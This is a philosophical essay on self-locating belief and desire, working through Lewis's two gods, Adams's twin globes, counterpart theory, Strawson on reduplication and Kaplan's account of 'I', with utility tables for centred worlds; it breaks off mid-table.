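Each row is one kind of world, so the eight cases fall into four kinds. The result is case 1, 3, 4 or 5 if Lingens goes down, and case 2, 6, 7 or 8 if he goes up. Cases 1 and 3 are the important pair because one is good and the other bad, but they belong to the same world, about 3,000 miles apart. A utility function on worlds would have to give them the same number.

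Robert Stalnaker, Lewis's main opponent on this subject, had argued that sets of worlds are the right objects for belief and desire because a rational agent chooses between possible situations. Lewis accepts that reasoning but points out that Lingens has to distinguish two possible situations inside a single world.

Let p be Lingens's probability of being at Stanford, and score good cases 1 and bad cases 0. Going down is good exactly when he is at Stanford, so its expected utility is p, and that of going up is 1 − p. He should go down if p is more than one half.

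If Lingens instead wanted as many amnesiacs as possible to get out, his goal wouldn't mention him, and the four rows would have values 1, 0, 2 and 1. He would still need p to choose, since going down frees someone only if he is at Stanford. Acting on a goal that is entirely about the world can therefore depend on self-locating beliefs. The two goals differ even when Lingens knows where he is. If a guide could fetch only one of the two men, fetching either would serve the generous goal equally well, but only fetching Lingens would serve "that I get out".

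### Could the gods be unsure which world they are in?

A haecceitist may deny that the gods know as much as Lewis supposes. Besides the gods' world, W, there is another world, V, with all the same qualities, in which the gods have traded places. A god who doesn't know whether he is on the tallest mountain doesn't know whether he lives in W or in V. On this analysis, he doesn't know an ordinary proposition, the one he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain".

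Lewis replies by granting V and supposing that the god on the tallest mountain knows that his world is W and not V. W still contains two mountains, and for all he knows he lives on either. He does know the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", because he knows every proposition that is true at W. But if he were the other god, the same words would express a different proposition, which is false at W. He doesn't know which god he is, so he doesn't know which proposition his words express, and therefore whether they are true.

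The same reply applies to goals. Suppose each god wants the tallest mountain for himself. A haecceitist can express this by saying that the god who has it in W ranks W above V and the other god ranks V above W. Each god can know both rankings in full but can't tell which is his own, so he can't use them to decide whether he would like to change places.

### Making the gods exactly alike

Lewis's gods differ in where they live and what they throw. Suppose instead that two gods, a and b, live on matching mountains and both throw manna, and that a half-turn about a line between them swaps them and leaves their world, w, unchanged. By Lewis's definition, (w, a) and (w, b) are still two centred worlds, because they pair the same world with different inhabitants, but they do not differ qualitatively.

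Whether they can differ in value depends on what we allow a utility function to respond to. Let σ be any rearrangement of individuals, and let σw be the world that results when the individuals in w trade roles accordingly. Call a utility function qualitative if it always gives (σw, σi) the same value as (w, i), so that only the roles matter and not who fills them. In the twin gods' world the half-turn is a σ that takes a to b and leaves w as it was. Therefore

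U(w, a) = U(σw, σa) = U(w, b)

A qualitative utility function has to value the two centres equally. Under it, neither god can prefer being this one to being that one.

Lewis's definition of a property doesn't impose this restriction. Any set of possible beings counts, so there is a property that only god a has, and a utility function could reward it. But his main argument for treating properties as the objects of belief gives a reason to exclude that property. Lewis imagines a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume and whose head matches Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. If the objects of belief are meant to describe states of the head and explain what people do, the two men must believe the same thing. Yet Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, while a proposition would be true for both or false for both. The object of their shared belief is therefore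 the property of being Hume, which only Hume has.

What is in the twin gods' heads is also the same, so if god a wanted the property of being a, b would want it too, and would be wishing to be the other god. That would be a strange wish for b to have, since he differs from a only in not being a. It is more natural to say that each wants a qualitative property, such as having plenty of manna.

Now suppose ten loaves fall, seven on one mountain and three on the other. The half-turn is no longer a symmetry, because it would move the seven loaves to the mountain that has three. The two centres differ qualitatively, so a qualitative utility function can give them different values.

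| How the loaves fall | Centre | "As many loaves as possible for me" | "I have more than my twin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five and five | either god | 5 | 0 |
| Seven and three | the god with seven | 7 | 1 |
| Seven and three | the god with three | 3 | 0 |

"I have more than my twin" can therefore be part of a goal wherever the twins have different amounts. Where the amounts are equal, it is false of both. Centres also separate the two outcomes for Ana, whose twin has a full store when hers is empty, and for the owner of the cracked sphere. When those outcomes were whole worlds, only a haecceitist could count two of them. With centres, an anti-haecceitist can also count two, by marking different owners in the same world. A qualitative function still can't express a wish that the seven loaves go to a and not to b, whichever of them the wisher is.

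In the example of four stores on a rectangle, there were 16 states, but an invariant utility function, one that gives the same value to states related by a symmetry, could take only seven independent values. Marking one store as the owner's turns the 16 states into 64 centred states, and a symmetry now moves the mark along with everything else. Every symmetry except the one that leaves everything in place moves all four corners, so each orbit contains four centred states, one for each position of the mark. An invariant function can therefore take 16 independent values, one for each orbit, which is as many as an unrestricted function on the original states. "Fill the marked store" is invariant, although "fill A" was not, so the symmetries rule out the owner's goal only if we leave out the mark.

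### Sceptics about "I"

Cappelen and Dever claim that the whole topic is an illusion. Magidor agrees, calling it a myth, and mainly criticises Lewis's move from worlds to centred worlds. These sceptics can accept that people have thoughts about themselves. Ninan explains in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that such thoughts might have features of their own without requiring any change to the theory of belief and desire.

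The sceptics mainly argue that the famous examples are cases of an older puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege. Someone can know that Hesperus is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus. Cappelen and Dever retell Perry's supermarket story to fit this puzzle. A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is spilling something, and keeps walking past Superman. When she realises that they are the same man, she stops looking and speaks to him. Her discovery changes what she does, just as Perry's did, but it isn't about herself.

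Exact duplicates don't obviously show that "I" works differently from a name. Suppose Perry thinks he may live in a universe that repeats itself, so that every qualitative description of him also fits someone else. He can still believe that he is making a mess, so this belief can't be that "the so-and-so" is making a mess. But as Ninan notes on the sceptics' behalf, a shopper who thinks the same about her universe can still believe that Superman is making a mess, so a description can't capture her belief either.

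The example of the two gods is harder to copy, and Ninan gives the sceptic two answers. One is that the manna-thrower knows that the manna-thrower lives on the tallest mountain but doesn't know that he himself does, just as a mortal may know something about Hesperus but not about Phosphorus. This is less convincing than it looks, because the mortal's puzzle would normally disappear once he learned that the planet people see in the evening is the one they see in the morning, and the gods already know every fact of that kind. The better answer is that the example refutes only Lewis's definition of a proposition as a set of worlds. If propositions are finer than that, there may be one that the god would express with "I am on the tallest mountain" and doesn't yet know. A sceptic who gives this answer can keep propositions as the objects of desire, but has to agree with Lewis that assigning each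 world a single number leaves something out of the god's goal.

The sceptics also deny that agents need "I" to act. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, imagine that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. They regard this as a complete explanation of why François ducks, although it includes no belief of the form "I am François".

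Cappelen and Dever use a model to explain why these beliefs move François's body and nobody else's. In the model, an agent has many intentions about the world and a stock of actions it can perform. The agent acts when an intention matches an action in the stock, and otherwise the intention leads to no action. Cappelen and Dever don't say that people work like this, but one possible agent is enough to refute the claim they are attacking, which is that an explanation without "I" must always be incomplete. Another of their examples is a god who only has to intend that there be a beer on the table for the beer to be there.

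These examples make a good case that action is possible without "I", but they don't show that wanting "that François not be shot" is the same as wanting "that I not be shot". If François loses his memory and sees a gun pointing at him, his wish not to be shot gives him a reason to duck at once, while a wish that François not be shot gives him none until he learns who he is. Salje (2019), in *The Essential Non-Indexical*, describes the reverse case of a third god, who can think "I" but can't identify herself with anyone she thinks of in other terms. She could want manna for herself and know exactly where the manna is going, but be unable to tell whether she is getting any.

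Ninan thinks that the sceptics are right about many of the standard examples but that a different one shows a special problem. A bear is chasing Ninan while a friend looks on. They agree that the bear is chasing Ninan and that it will maul him unless he curls up into a ball, and both want him to escape. Two common assumptions now conflict:

- People who agree about how things are, and about how they would like them to be, have beliefs and desires with the same content.
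- People whose relevant beliefs and desires have the same content will, other things being equal, do the same thing.

Together these imply that the friend will curl up too, but the friend is more likely to shout for help. Cappelen and Dever's book suggests the answer that other things aren't equal, because the friend can't perform the action "that Ninan curls up". Ninan replies that there is also the ordinary action of curling up, which both can perform. He then argues that the conflict doesn't arise without "I". If two people both believe that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira and both want to visit it, both will look for a route to Elmira.

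Ninan's argument seems to succeed. He and his friend could have the same utility function on worlds and give the same probability to every world, yet it would be rational for them to act differently because they differ in who they take themselves to be. Ninan concludes that one kind of content can't both explain action and account for agreement, so a theory needs something different for each.

### Stalnaker's alternative and an argument from 2025

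Stalnaker uses centred worlds to describe a believer's state of mind but keeps ordinary propositions as what people believe. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* sets out the rule that makes this possible. In each world that a person can't rule out, there is only one inhabitant he might be. Someone who doesn't know who he is must therefore be unsure which world he is in, so Lewis's gods are impossible.

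Lingens fits the rule if we give him two worlds to consider. In the actual world, he is Lingens and he is hungry. In the other, he is Perry, Perry is hungry and Lingens has eaten. Lingens then knows that he is hungry but doesn't know that Lingens is. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* finds a difficulty with names. On the simplest way of reading belief reports off these models, Lingens can believe something without believing that Lingens believes it, which breaks a principle that Stalnaker accepts. This happens because in some of the worlds Lingens can't rule out, the name "Lingens" refers to another man with other beliefs. Treating names as descriptions would save the principle but create other problems.

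Stalnaker's rule raises a further problem for anti-haecceitists, who reject worlds that differ only in which god is where. Under the rule, gods who know every qualitative fact but are unsure who they are must be unsure between such worlds. An anti-haecceitist who follows Stalnaker therefore has to say that these gods can't be unsure who they are. That is easy to accept when the gods are exactly alike, since neither has any qualitative fact about himself left to discover, but much harder when one throws manna and the other thunderbolts.

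Stalnaker also worried that people couldn't communicate if they believed properties. Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, turn this worry into a proof. Hume and Heimson both believe the property of being Hume, but they don't agree, because one is right and the other is wrong. Lewis therefore needs an account of agreement other than believing the same property. Suppose Lingens now knows who he is but not whether the man talking to him is Lauben or Harold. The man says that he is tired. Caie and Ninan hold that Lingens agrees with him only if he believes a property that Lingens would have in exactly the possible worlds where that man is tired. If the man is Lauben, these are the worlds where Lauben is tired, and if he is Harold, they are the worlds where Harold is tired. No single property fits both cases, so Lingens can't know of any property that believing it would make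 him agree with the man. Yet he plainly can understand the man and agree with him.

A defender of Lewis might say that Lingens agrees by taking himself to be talking to a tired man. Caie and Ninan can't accept this, because their proof requires a match even in worlds where the man is tired but isn't talking to Lingens. The strength of the proof depends on whether agreement requires a match in those worlds.

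Even if the proof succeeds, it leaves self-referring goals largely unaffected. Caie and Ninan make propositions the objects of belief and knowledge but keep self-ascription as a separate relation to properties. To show why, they borrow an example from Stalnaker in which Albert is in the kitchen, Boris is in the basement, and each knows where both of them are. The two men believe the same propositions, but Albert takes himself to be in the kitchen and Boris takes himself to be in the basement. Desire also requires less agreement than conversation does. Ana and Ben can each want their own store to be full without both wanting any one proposition to be true.

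Caie and Ninan's theory treats exact twins differently from Lewis's. Lewis would have the twin gods self-ascribe the same properties, because their heads are exactly alike. In the simpler of Caie and Ninan's two versions, to self-ascribe a property is to believe, of the individual one actually is, that it has the property. The gods would then self-ascribe different properties, since everything that god a self-ascribes would include being a.

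### Worlds without the owner

A centred world always has someone at its centre, so a utility function on centred worlds gives no score to a world in which the goal's owner doesn't exist. Nolan's objection that Lewis misrepresents desires about such worlds also applies to such utility functions. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes a man called Sadsack who wants not to exist. On Lewis's account, Sadsack wants to have the property of non-existence, which nothing has in any world, so no world could satisfy him. Goals that don't mention their owner raise the same problem. Turner wishes for world peace, and would prefer a peaceful world to one at war even if he existed in neither.

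Turner repairs the account by replacing the property with a function that takes a person and returns a proposition. Applied to Sadsack, the function for not existing returns the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist. We judge from outside whether a world fits that proposition, so Sadsack doesn't have to exist in that world to have the property. The repair works for Sadsack, whom we can tell apart from everyone else. But suppose one of the twin gods wants not to exist, and consider a world with only one god. Turner's function determines whether his wish is satisfied there only if there is a fact about which twin is missing.

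## Adams's twin globes: does it matter which twin is destroyed?

Turner's repair works for the twin gods only if there is a fact about which of two exact twins is missing. Adams argues in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* that there can be such a fact. He calls Black's two globes Castor and Pollux and compares three worlds.

| World | Until time t | From t onward |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | the globes match exactly | both last for ever |
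| w2 | as in w1 | Castor vanishes, Pollux lasts for ever |
| w3 | as in w1 | Pollux vanishes, Castor lasts for ever |

The same qualitative description fits w2 and w3, since in both worlds two globes match in every way until t, when one of them vanishes. Adams still thinks the worlds are different. He imagines someone who lives on one globe, Castor, and has an exact twin on the other, Pollux. From her point of view, he says, the worlds differ as "being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated instead" do. Strawson's duplicated universe raises the separate problem of how she manages to refer to one globe and not the other.

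### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. There could be two exactly similar globes with exactly similar inhabitants.
2. Castor could have vanished at t while Pollux lasted, and Pollux could have vanished while Castor lasted.
3. These outcomes do not differ qualitatively.
4. The woman on Castor dies in one outcome and her twin dies in the other, and it is reasonable for her to care which.
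5. If it is reasonable to care which of two outcomes comes about, they differ in how the world is.

Therefore two possible worlds can differ without differing qualitatively, which is haecceitism. Self-concern is the evidence in premise 4, and premise 5 is the step from that evidence to a conclusion about the world. Adams doesn't state premise 5. He says only that her point of view makes it vivid that the difference is real.

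In *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals* (2012), Kment replaces the globes with two motionless particles in otherwise empty space. According to Kment, most philosophers would accept premise 2. Either particle could disappear while the other remained. Philosophers disagree about whether the two outcomes are two worlds or one world described twice, since each is just the other turned through 180 degrees. Kment suspects that appeals to intuition end in a draw at best.

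Intuitions seem weaker when nobody's life is at stake. Adams also imagines the globes approaching and receding in an infinite series of exactly similar pulsations, any of which could have been the last. Infinitely many pulsations would have preceded the last one in every case, so these possibilities match qualitatively too. But it is hard to care which pulsation comes last. Similarly, Fara (2009), in *Dear Haecceitism*, finds it hard to accept that her daughter's yellow toy bunny and its blue twin could have swapped colours, names and histories, but much easier to accept that she herself might have lived in a different epoch of a history that repeats exactly.

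Adams calls his view Moderate Haecceitism, and it implies that a person could not have been a plutonium atom or a football game. He later added a further limit, and *Time and Thisness* (Adams 1986) summarises it as the view that possibilities are purely qualitative except where they involve individuals that actually exist. Castor and Pollux don't exist, so for us there is only one possibility in which one of two such globes vanishes. If they existed, there would be two. The woman on Castor is therefore more than an illustration, because she could think about possibilities that are not available to us.

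### Twins who differ by one dream

A follower of Leibniz can reject premise 1 by denying that exact twins are possible. Adams replies with his twin dreamers, who differ only in the number of horns on the dragon in a nightmare. He again compares three worlds.

| World | Adams's dragon | His twin's dragon |
|---|---|---|
| w | ten horns | seven horns |
| w′ | seven horns | seven horns |
| w″ | seven horns | ten horns |

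In w, the two men differ in how many horns they dreamed of, so even Leibniz would count them as two. But Adams could surely have dreamed of seven horns instead, with almost nothing else changed. In that world, w′, two men match exactly.

The argument depends on three assumptions about identity across worlds. First, w′ could contain Adams and his twin themselves, not merely men who resemble them. Second, people who are distinct in one world are distinct in any world that contains them both. Third, w″ is possible if w′ is. Otherwise Adams would be the only one who could have had the ten-horned dream in those circumstances, which would be a qualitative difference between the men even in w′.

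A follower of Leibniz will probably reject the first assumption and say that the two men could not both have existed without some difference between them. Adams can reply with his point that they were already two people before the dreams.

Adams also points out that the question of haecceitism arises for w and w″, though neither contains exact twins. The two worlds match qualitatively, but the men have traded dreams. Roberts (2026), in *Speaking for Haecceitists*, uses an example of this kind, in which a collision produces two intrinsically identical particles that fly off along slightly different paths. If the particles couldn't have traded paths, only one of them could have taken a given path, even though both have the same origin and internal nature. Roberts thinks this would need an explanation and that there doesn't seem to be one.

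### One world, two possibilities

Lewis replied to arguments like these in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), using his theory of counterparts. On this theory, a person could have been a taxi driver if some possible world contains a taxi driver who resembles her in the right way. That taxi driver is her counterpart. A person can have several counterparts in one world, and each represents a different way she might have been. In Lewis's words, "Possibilities are not always possible worlds" (quoted in J. S. Russell, *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, 2013).

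Let v be the world in which one of two matching globes vanishes. The woman on Castor has two counterparts in v, the victim and the survivor. She could therefore have been either one, and both possibilities belong to v. Lewis called this a "cheap substitute" for haecceitism because it provides the extra possibility without an extra world.

We must choose the twins' counterparts together, because if we chose them separately, we could match both twins with the victim and conclude that both could have died in a world where one survives. Russell describes a repair that matches whole lists of individuals. The list "woman on Castor, woman on Pollux" has two acceptable matches in v, "victim, survivor" and "survivor, victim". A centred world resembles such a list with only one name. Lewis (1983), in *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, had already treated a thinker's alternatives as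 possible individuals situated in worlds, instead of as worlds.

### Scoring the victim and the survivor

Suppose each twin cares only about her own survival and gives 0 to dying at t and 1 to surviving.

| What she scores | Woman on Castor | Woman on Pollux |
|---|---|---|
| w2: Castor vanishes | 0 | 1 |
| w3: Pollux vanishes | 1 | 0 |
| v as a whole | one number | one number |
| v centred on the victim | 0 | 0 |
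| v centred on the survivor | 1 | 1 |

A haecceitist can use the first two rows. An anti-haecceitist who scores whole worlds has only the third, and no score for it works. If the woman on Castor gives v a score of 0, she treats her twin's death as her own. If she gives it 1, she ignores her own death. If she gives it ½, the score stays at ½ even after t, when she has found out whether she is alive.

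By adding centres to worlds, the anti-haecceitist can recover both scores from a single world. The twins can also share one utility function, whereas the haecceitist has to give them opposite ones. This is an advantage, because nothing in the twins' heads differs before t.

The extra world doesn't fully account for self-concern either. If an oracle announced that w2 is actual, a woman who had forgotten which globe is called Castor would be in the position of Lewis's gods and still wouldn't know whether to be afraid. Even a haecceitist therefore has to specify the woman's place in the world, and once we have specified it, v alone provides the two outcomes she cares about. Premise 4 is true, but it supports centred worlds at least as well as it supports haecceitism.

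### Before anything has happened

The example is harder for Lewis if we consider it before t, when nothing that has happened distinguishes the victim from the survivor. A utility function on complete histories can still distinguish them, because living on a globe that will vanish at t is a qualitative property that only the victim has, even before t.

The subject of her fear differs between the two accounts. For a haecceitist, the woman on Castor may be unsure whether her world is w2 or w3. On Lewis's account, she may know that her world is v and be unsure which of its inhabitants she is. She is then asking where she already is in a complete history, not which of two things will happen. That is a strange way to describe someone waiting to see whether her globe will vanish. It is less strange for anyone who thinks the future is already settled, since a lottery player can ask before the draw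 whether she is holding the winning ticket. Someone who thinks the future is open will reply that there is no victim before t, so she cannot already be the victim.

Objective chances raise a further difficulty. Suppose a law of nature ensures that exactly one of the globes will vanish at t. If the law is qualitative, it can't favour one of two globes that have always matched, so each has a chance of ½. A haecceitist gives ½ to w2 and ½ to w3, and the woman's expected utility is

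½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

An anti-haecceitist who gives chances to whole worlds must give v a chance of 1. "Castor vanishes" is true at v if we match Castor with the globe that vanishes, so it gets a chance of 1. "Pollux vanishes" also gets a chance of 1 if we match Pollux with that globe instead, although the chance that both vanish is 0. Kment argues that anti-haecceitism has absurd consequences when chances attach to sets of worlds. The natural repair is to give ½ to v centred on the victim and ½ to v centred on the survivor, which makes her expected utility ½ again.

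Kment anticipates a repair of this kind. He replies that whatever we assign the chances to plays the role of possible worlds, so we should call those things worlds, and haecceitism is true after all. This is a serious objection to Lewis's claim to have avoided haecceitism, but it makes no difference to the woman on Castor, whose expected utility is the same whether or not we call those things worlds.

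The law also raises a problem for haecceitists. On their view, someone who knew the law and the whole past could predict everything qualitative about the future but not who would die, so determinism would be false. Roberts shows that determinism fails in this way whenever the laws are qualitative and two qualitatively identical worlds share a past but differ in who does what later. He proposes that when people talk about what is physically possible, they usually hold fixed which individual fills which role in each complete qualitative state. On this proposal, only one of w2 and w3 counts as physically possible, though both are possible in the widest sense.

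Roberts calls this "cheap anti-haecceitism" because it reverses Lewis's trade-off. It preserves determinism in ordinary talk, but it wouldn't help the woman on Castor make plans. Roberts expects it to be vague which arrangement we hold fixed, and no qualitative evidence from before t would tell her whether she survives in that arrangement.

### Is the substitute really cheap?

Fara argues that Lewis's view fails once we add the word "actually". Suppose history repeats exactly and Fara lives in its 17th epoch. Her double in the 18th is her counterpart, which is why she might have lived in the 18th. But the double lives there in the actual world, so it seems that Fara might *actually* have lived in the 18th. On the standard reading of "actually", whatever is possibly actual is actual, so Fara actually lives in the 18th epoch as well as the 17th.

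By the same reasoning, the woman on Castor in w1 actually lives on Pollux too. Lewis's defender can block the conclusion by refusing to count the actual world as a possibility, but Fara thinks that is no better. She would keep counterparts but drop the requirement that resemblance alone determines them, which brings back a second world. Russell (2012), in *Actuality for Counterpart Theorists*, defends Lewis's side by arguing that words like "possibly" shift which actual person a counterpart represents, and that a careful theory can account for the shift. This dispute over how to interpret "actually" doesn't affect the scores of 0 and 1, which require only that the victim and the survivor be different centres.

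A different complaint is that Lewis has changed the subject. Skow (2012), in *More on Haecceitism and Possible Worlds*, defines haecceitism without mentioning worlds, as the view that the universe could be non-qualitatively different without being qualitatively different. Lewis seems to accept that view. De (2022), in *Haecceitism and counterpart theory*, also argues that Lewis's theory implies haecceitism, but considers this harmless because Lewis is really concerned with more general claims about which facts determine which others.

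Skow's example, as Russell reports it, is Leibniz's argument against absolute space. If space existed independently of matter, God could have put all matter somewhere else in it and would have had no reason to choose one place over another. Some philosophers answer that the shifted arrangement is a different possibility but not a different world. Skow replies that God would still need a reason to choose between the possibilities. Similarly, the woman on Castor has two possibilities to consider and fears only one of them, whether or not they belong to different worlds.

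To motivate the distinction between possibilities and worlds, Russell suggests that worlds differ only in objective facts, while possibilities can also differ in the perspective from which we describe those facts. In relativity, a redwood's height depends on the frame of reference, so two descriptions can give different heights without disagreeing about anything objective. "Castor vanishes" and "Pollux vanishes" could differ in the same way. Shamik Dasgupta defends the view that the basic facts concern only patterns of qualities and relations, not particular individuals. On this view, neither description would state a basic fact.

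The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 5. Russell considers the idea that it makes no sense to care about something that isn't an objective fact, although it surely makes sense to care whether you are the one who dies. He leaves open three responses: that people can reasonably care about non-factual matters, that we can redescribe her concern in qualitative terms, or that Adams was right. The centred scores support the second response, at least when the victim and the survivor have different futures.

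### Could she stop caring which twin dies?

The woman on Castor could also give up premise 4 and decide that the difference gives her no reason to prefer either outcome. Derek Parfit held a similar view about a person whose brain is split between two bodies. Saying that he would be one of the resulting people and saying that he would be the other are, in words that Russell quotes, "merely two different descriptions of the very same course of events". If the same is true of the globes, she is not comparing two different outcomes.

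She also seems unable ever to act on a preference that rests on a bare difference in identity. Suppose each twin has a lever that makes the other globe more likely to vanish. While the twins match, they both pull or both refrain, and the chances remain equal. If only one has a lever, or chance makes only one pull, they no longer match. "The woman who pulled the lever" is then a qualitative description, and a preference that she survive doesn't require haecceitism.

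But people often care about things that may not be objective facts. Philosophers disagree about whether there is an objective present, yet those who deny it are still glad when a bad day is over.

Giving up the preference would also be drastic, because a woman who scored the two centres equally would not mind dying as long as her twin lived. The victim and the survivor differ qualitatively, since only the survivor is alive after t.

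Adams's dreamers make that attitude look even stranger. If her death is unimportant because her twin is exactly like her, three extra horns in a forgotten dream would make it important again. She could avoid this sudden jump by caring about other people in proportion to how much they resemble her. Suppose she values a near-twin's survival at 0.99 of her own. She should then accept death in exchange for any improvement to the twin's life worth more than 0.01 on the same scale. Someone might admire that goal, but it replaces the goal "that I survive" rather than clarifying it.

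The case for revision is stronger when the person who cares is neither twin. Imagine an observer halfway between the globes whose body is unchanged by the half-turn that swaps them. It has a friend on each globe, and the friends match exactly until one globe vanishes. Marking the observer doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, because in each it loses one friend and keeps another exactly like the first. A qualitative utility function must therefore give both outcomes the same score.

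A haecceitist could let the observer prefer that the friend on Castor survive, but it is hard to see what the preference could be based on, since the observer has the same history with both friends. The observer might still say that losing one friend would be a different loss from losing the other, and a haecceitist can agree without calling either loss worse.

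## Strawson's duplicated universe: does pointing settle what "this" and "mine" refer to?

Adams's argument assumes that the woman on Castor can refer to her own globe and not to its twin. She can't do this by description, because any qualitative description of one globe fits the other. In the first chapter of *Individuals* (1959), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed how anyone refers to one particular thing. He concluded that we ultimately do it by relating everything we talk about to things we can point at.

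### Descriptions and the distant double

Strawson begins with conversation, in which a speaker mentions a particular and the hearer identifies it if she knows which one he means. In *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, Latta explains that, apart from places and times, something counts as a particular only if there could be another thing exactly like it. The pen in Latta's hand is a particular, but sobriety and the number three are not. So any person or object that a speaker mentions could have an exact double.

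A speaker can point to something that is in view. Otherwise he needs a description, and Strawson's difficulty is that even a very detailed description might fit something else. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on the chapter, uses the example of the composer Mahler, whom someone might describe as the Austrian who wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma and died in 1911. A distant sector of the universe might contain another man who fits this description, along with another Alma and another Austria. Strawson calls this possibility massive reduplication. Adding detail to the description won't rule it out, though we may be sure that no such sector exists.

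In practice nobody worries about this, and Strawson grants that context is usually enough, but he also wants to explain why we are entitled not to worry. He answers that a successful description connects its object to something present. "The composer of that music", said while the music is playing, can't refer to the distant Mahler, who didn't compose what the speaker is hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* gives the example of James I, whom we can identify as the king who came to the throne in 1603 because we know how long ago 1603 was. According to Strawson, everything we can talk about has a place in a single framework of space and time, and so do we. He argues that we have to accept this to think about particular things as we do, rather than deducing it from anything more basic.

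A pointing gesture usually needs a description, such as "that symphony" or "that store", to make clear what the speaker is pointing at. Suppose the orchestra plays the Sixth so badly that the sound better fits a piece by another composer. It is then unclear whom "the composer of that music" refers to, since the speaker might be pointing at the sounds or at the work the players are attempting.

### When the twin points too

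Suppose Ana's valley has an exact twin, and a half-turn that swaps the two valleys leaves her whole world unchanged. She puts her hand on her grain store and says "this store", and her twin does the same at the same moment. Each woman has met Strawson's requirement, and each refers to the store under her own hand. Ana can do this without a complete qualitative description of the world, and someone who had only that description couldn't tell us which store she means.

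Whether Ana can identify other things by their relation to "this store" depends on which symmetries leave her in place. In the earlier example of four stores on a rectangle, only the trivial symmetry keeps corner A where it is, so from A she can identify each of the other stores by its distance, which is two miles, three miles or about 3.6 miles. If the rectangle were a square with sides of two miles, reflection in the diagonal through A would keep A in place but swap its two neighbours, so "the store two miles from here" would fit both. To tell them apart, Ana needs a direction as well as a position. If she stands at A and faces one neighbour, she can call it "the store ahead of me", because the reflection would turn her to face the other.

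Black's dialogue includes the same condition, when B says that the spheres share all their properties "in the absence of any asymmetric observer". The observer halfway between Adams's globes was symmetrical, but it can't stay symmetrical while pointing at one globe. If it raises a single arm, the half-turn no longer leaves its body unchanged.

*Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* suggests that we understand how exactly similar objects can be distinct by imagining one on our left and one on our right, and that we would lack this idea if we pictured the world from no point of view. This goes too far, since the distance between Black's spheres is enough to show that there are two, though a viewpoint does give us a way to pick one out.

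Pointing doesn't settle which store is "mine", however. Suppose that one night strangers carry both women, asleep, along matching routes into each other's beds. The world stays symmetrical throughout. In the morning each woman puts her hand on the nearest store and says "this is mine". Each has referred to a store, but both are wrong about owning it, because each bought the store in the other valley, and nothing they can see would reveal the mistake.

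"Mine" depends on a history that connects the owner to the store, and pointing picks out only the store that is there now. Strawson knew that people must be able to recognise places and objects again as they move around. He also argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it is incoherent to reject our ways of recognising things again while still thinking of them as parts of one framework. That may be a good reply to a general sceptic, but Ana could still be mistaken in a particular case.

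### Naming a sphere from outside

Ana can at least touch her store, but a reader of Black's dialogue is outside the universe of the two spheres. The speakers argue at length over whether someone outside it can name one of the spheres. A asks B to consider whichever sphere he likes, and compares this to asking someone to take any book off a shelf. B replies that he knows how to take down a book but has no way to pick out one sphere rather than the other.

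B admits that a visitor could enter the universe, see a sphere on his left and call it "*a*". But that would be a different universe, with three things in it. It also doesn't help to define "*a*" as the sphere that a visitor would mark first if one came. B compares this to speaking of the first daisy on his lawn that a child would pick if a child came along. That description doesn't distinguish any daisy now.

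B also likens A to mathematicians who think the axiom of choice lets them choose something without a criterion. The axiom states that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that selects one member from each, but it doesn't specify that function. The comparison is fair as a point about identification, but A doesn't need the axiom. With just two spheres, ordinary logic allows him to say "let *a* be one of them" and reason about *a*, as long as his conclusion doesn't depend on which sphere *a* is.

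A then imagines a traveller who has visited the spheres and named them Castor and Pollux. He argues that being two miles from Castor is a different property from being two miles from Pollux. B answers that the traveller, on finding the spheres exactly alike, would see that the two phrases meant the same. But they can't mean the same, because Pollux is two miles from Castor and not from itself.

B's better reply is that the names belong to the traveller, and A can't use them for a universe the traveller never visited. When A insists that the properties must have been there all along, B tells him, "You can't speak, but you won't be silent." B is right that A has no name for either property, but that is a fact about A and doesn't show that the properties don't exist.

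### Two languages or two variables

Adams uses the names Castor and Pollux himself, and he defends this in a footnote with two answers. In the "imaginative answer", each globe has a society of language users, and we are speaking the language of the people on Castor. The other society's language sounds exactly the same, but in it "Castor" refers to Pollux and "Pollux" to Castor. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, describes a similar situation in ordinary life. David Hume and David Kaplan share the generic name "David", but each has his own specific name, which happens to sound like the other's.

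This works for the inhabitants, but an outsider who claims to speak the language of the Castor-dwellers must already have singled them out. The inhabitants couldn't help by agreeing on a common language over the radio. If each woman proposes "Castor" for her own globe, they do so simultaneously, and any tie-breaking rule will give them matching results. Even if they did end up with one shared word for one of the globes, the half-turn would swap the globes and leave the pattern of everyone's speech unchanged. If that pattern determined what the word referred to, the word would have to refer to the other globe as well.

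Adams's "sober answer" treats the names as variables in disguise. The part of his argument about vanishing globes that needs names then becomes

∃x ∃y [ x ≠ y ∧ ◇(x vanishes ∧ y lasts) ∧ ◇(y vanishes ∧ x lasts) ]

where x and y range over the two globes and ◇ means "it could be that". There are two globes, and either could vanish while the other lasts. The formula doesn't pick out a globe, and Adams's argument doesn't require it to.

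If we replace the name in Ana's goal, "Castor's store is full", with a variable, we get "there is an x such that x's store is full", or more plainly, "some store is full". Her twin's store would satisfy this new goal just as well as her own would.

### The rule for "I" and what it refers to

Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) explains how the twins can use the same words in the same sense and still refer to different things. He distinguishes an expression's content, which is what it contributes in a given context, from its character, which is the rule that determines its content in each context. The character of "I" is roughly that it refers to whoever is speaking. Every English speaker knows this rule, even without knowing who is speaking.

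| | Ana | Her twin |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | "I must fill my store" | "I must fill my store" |
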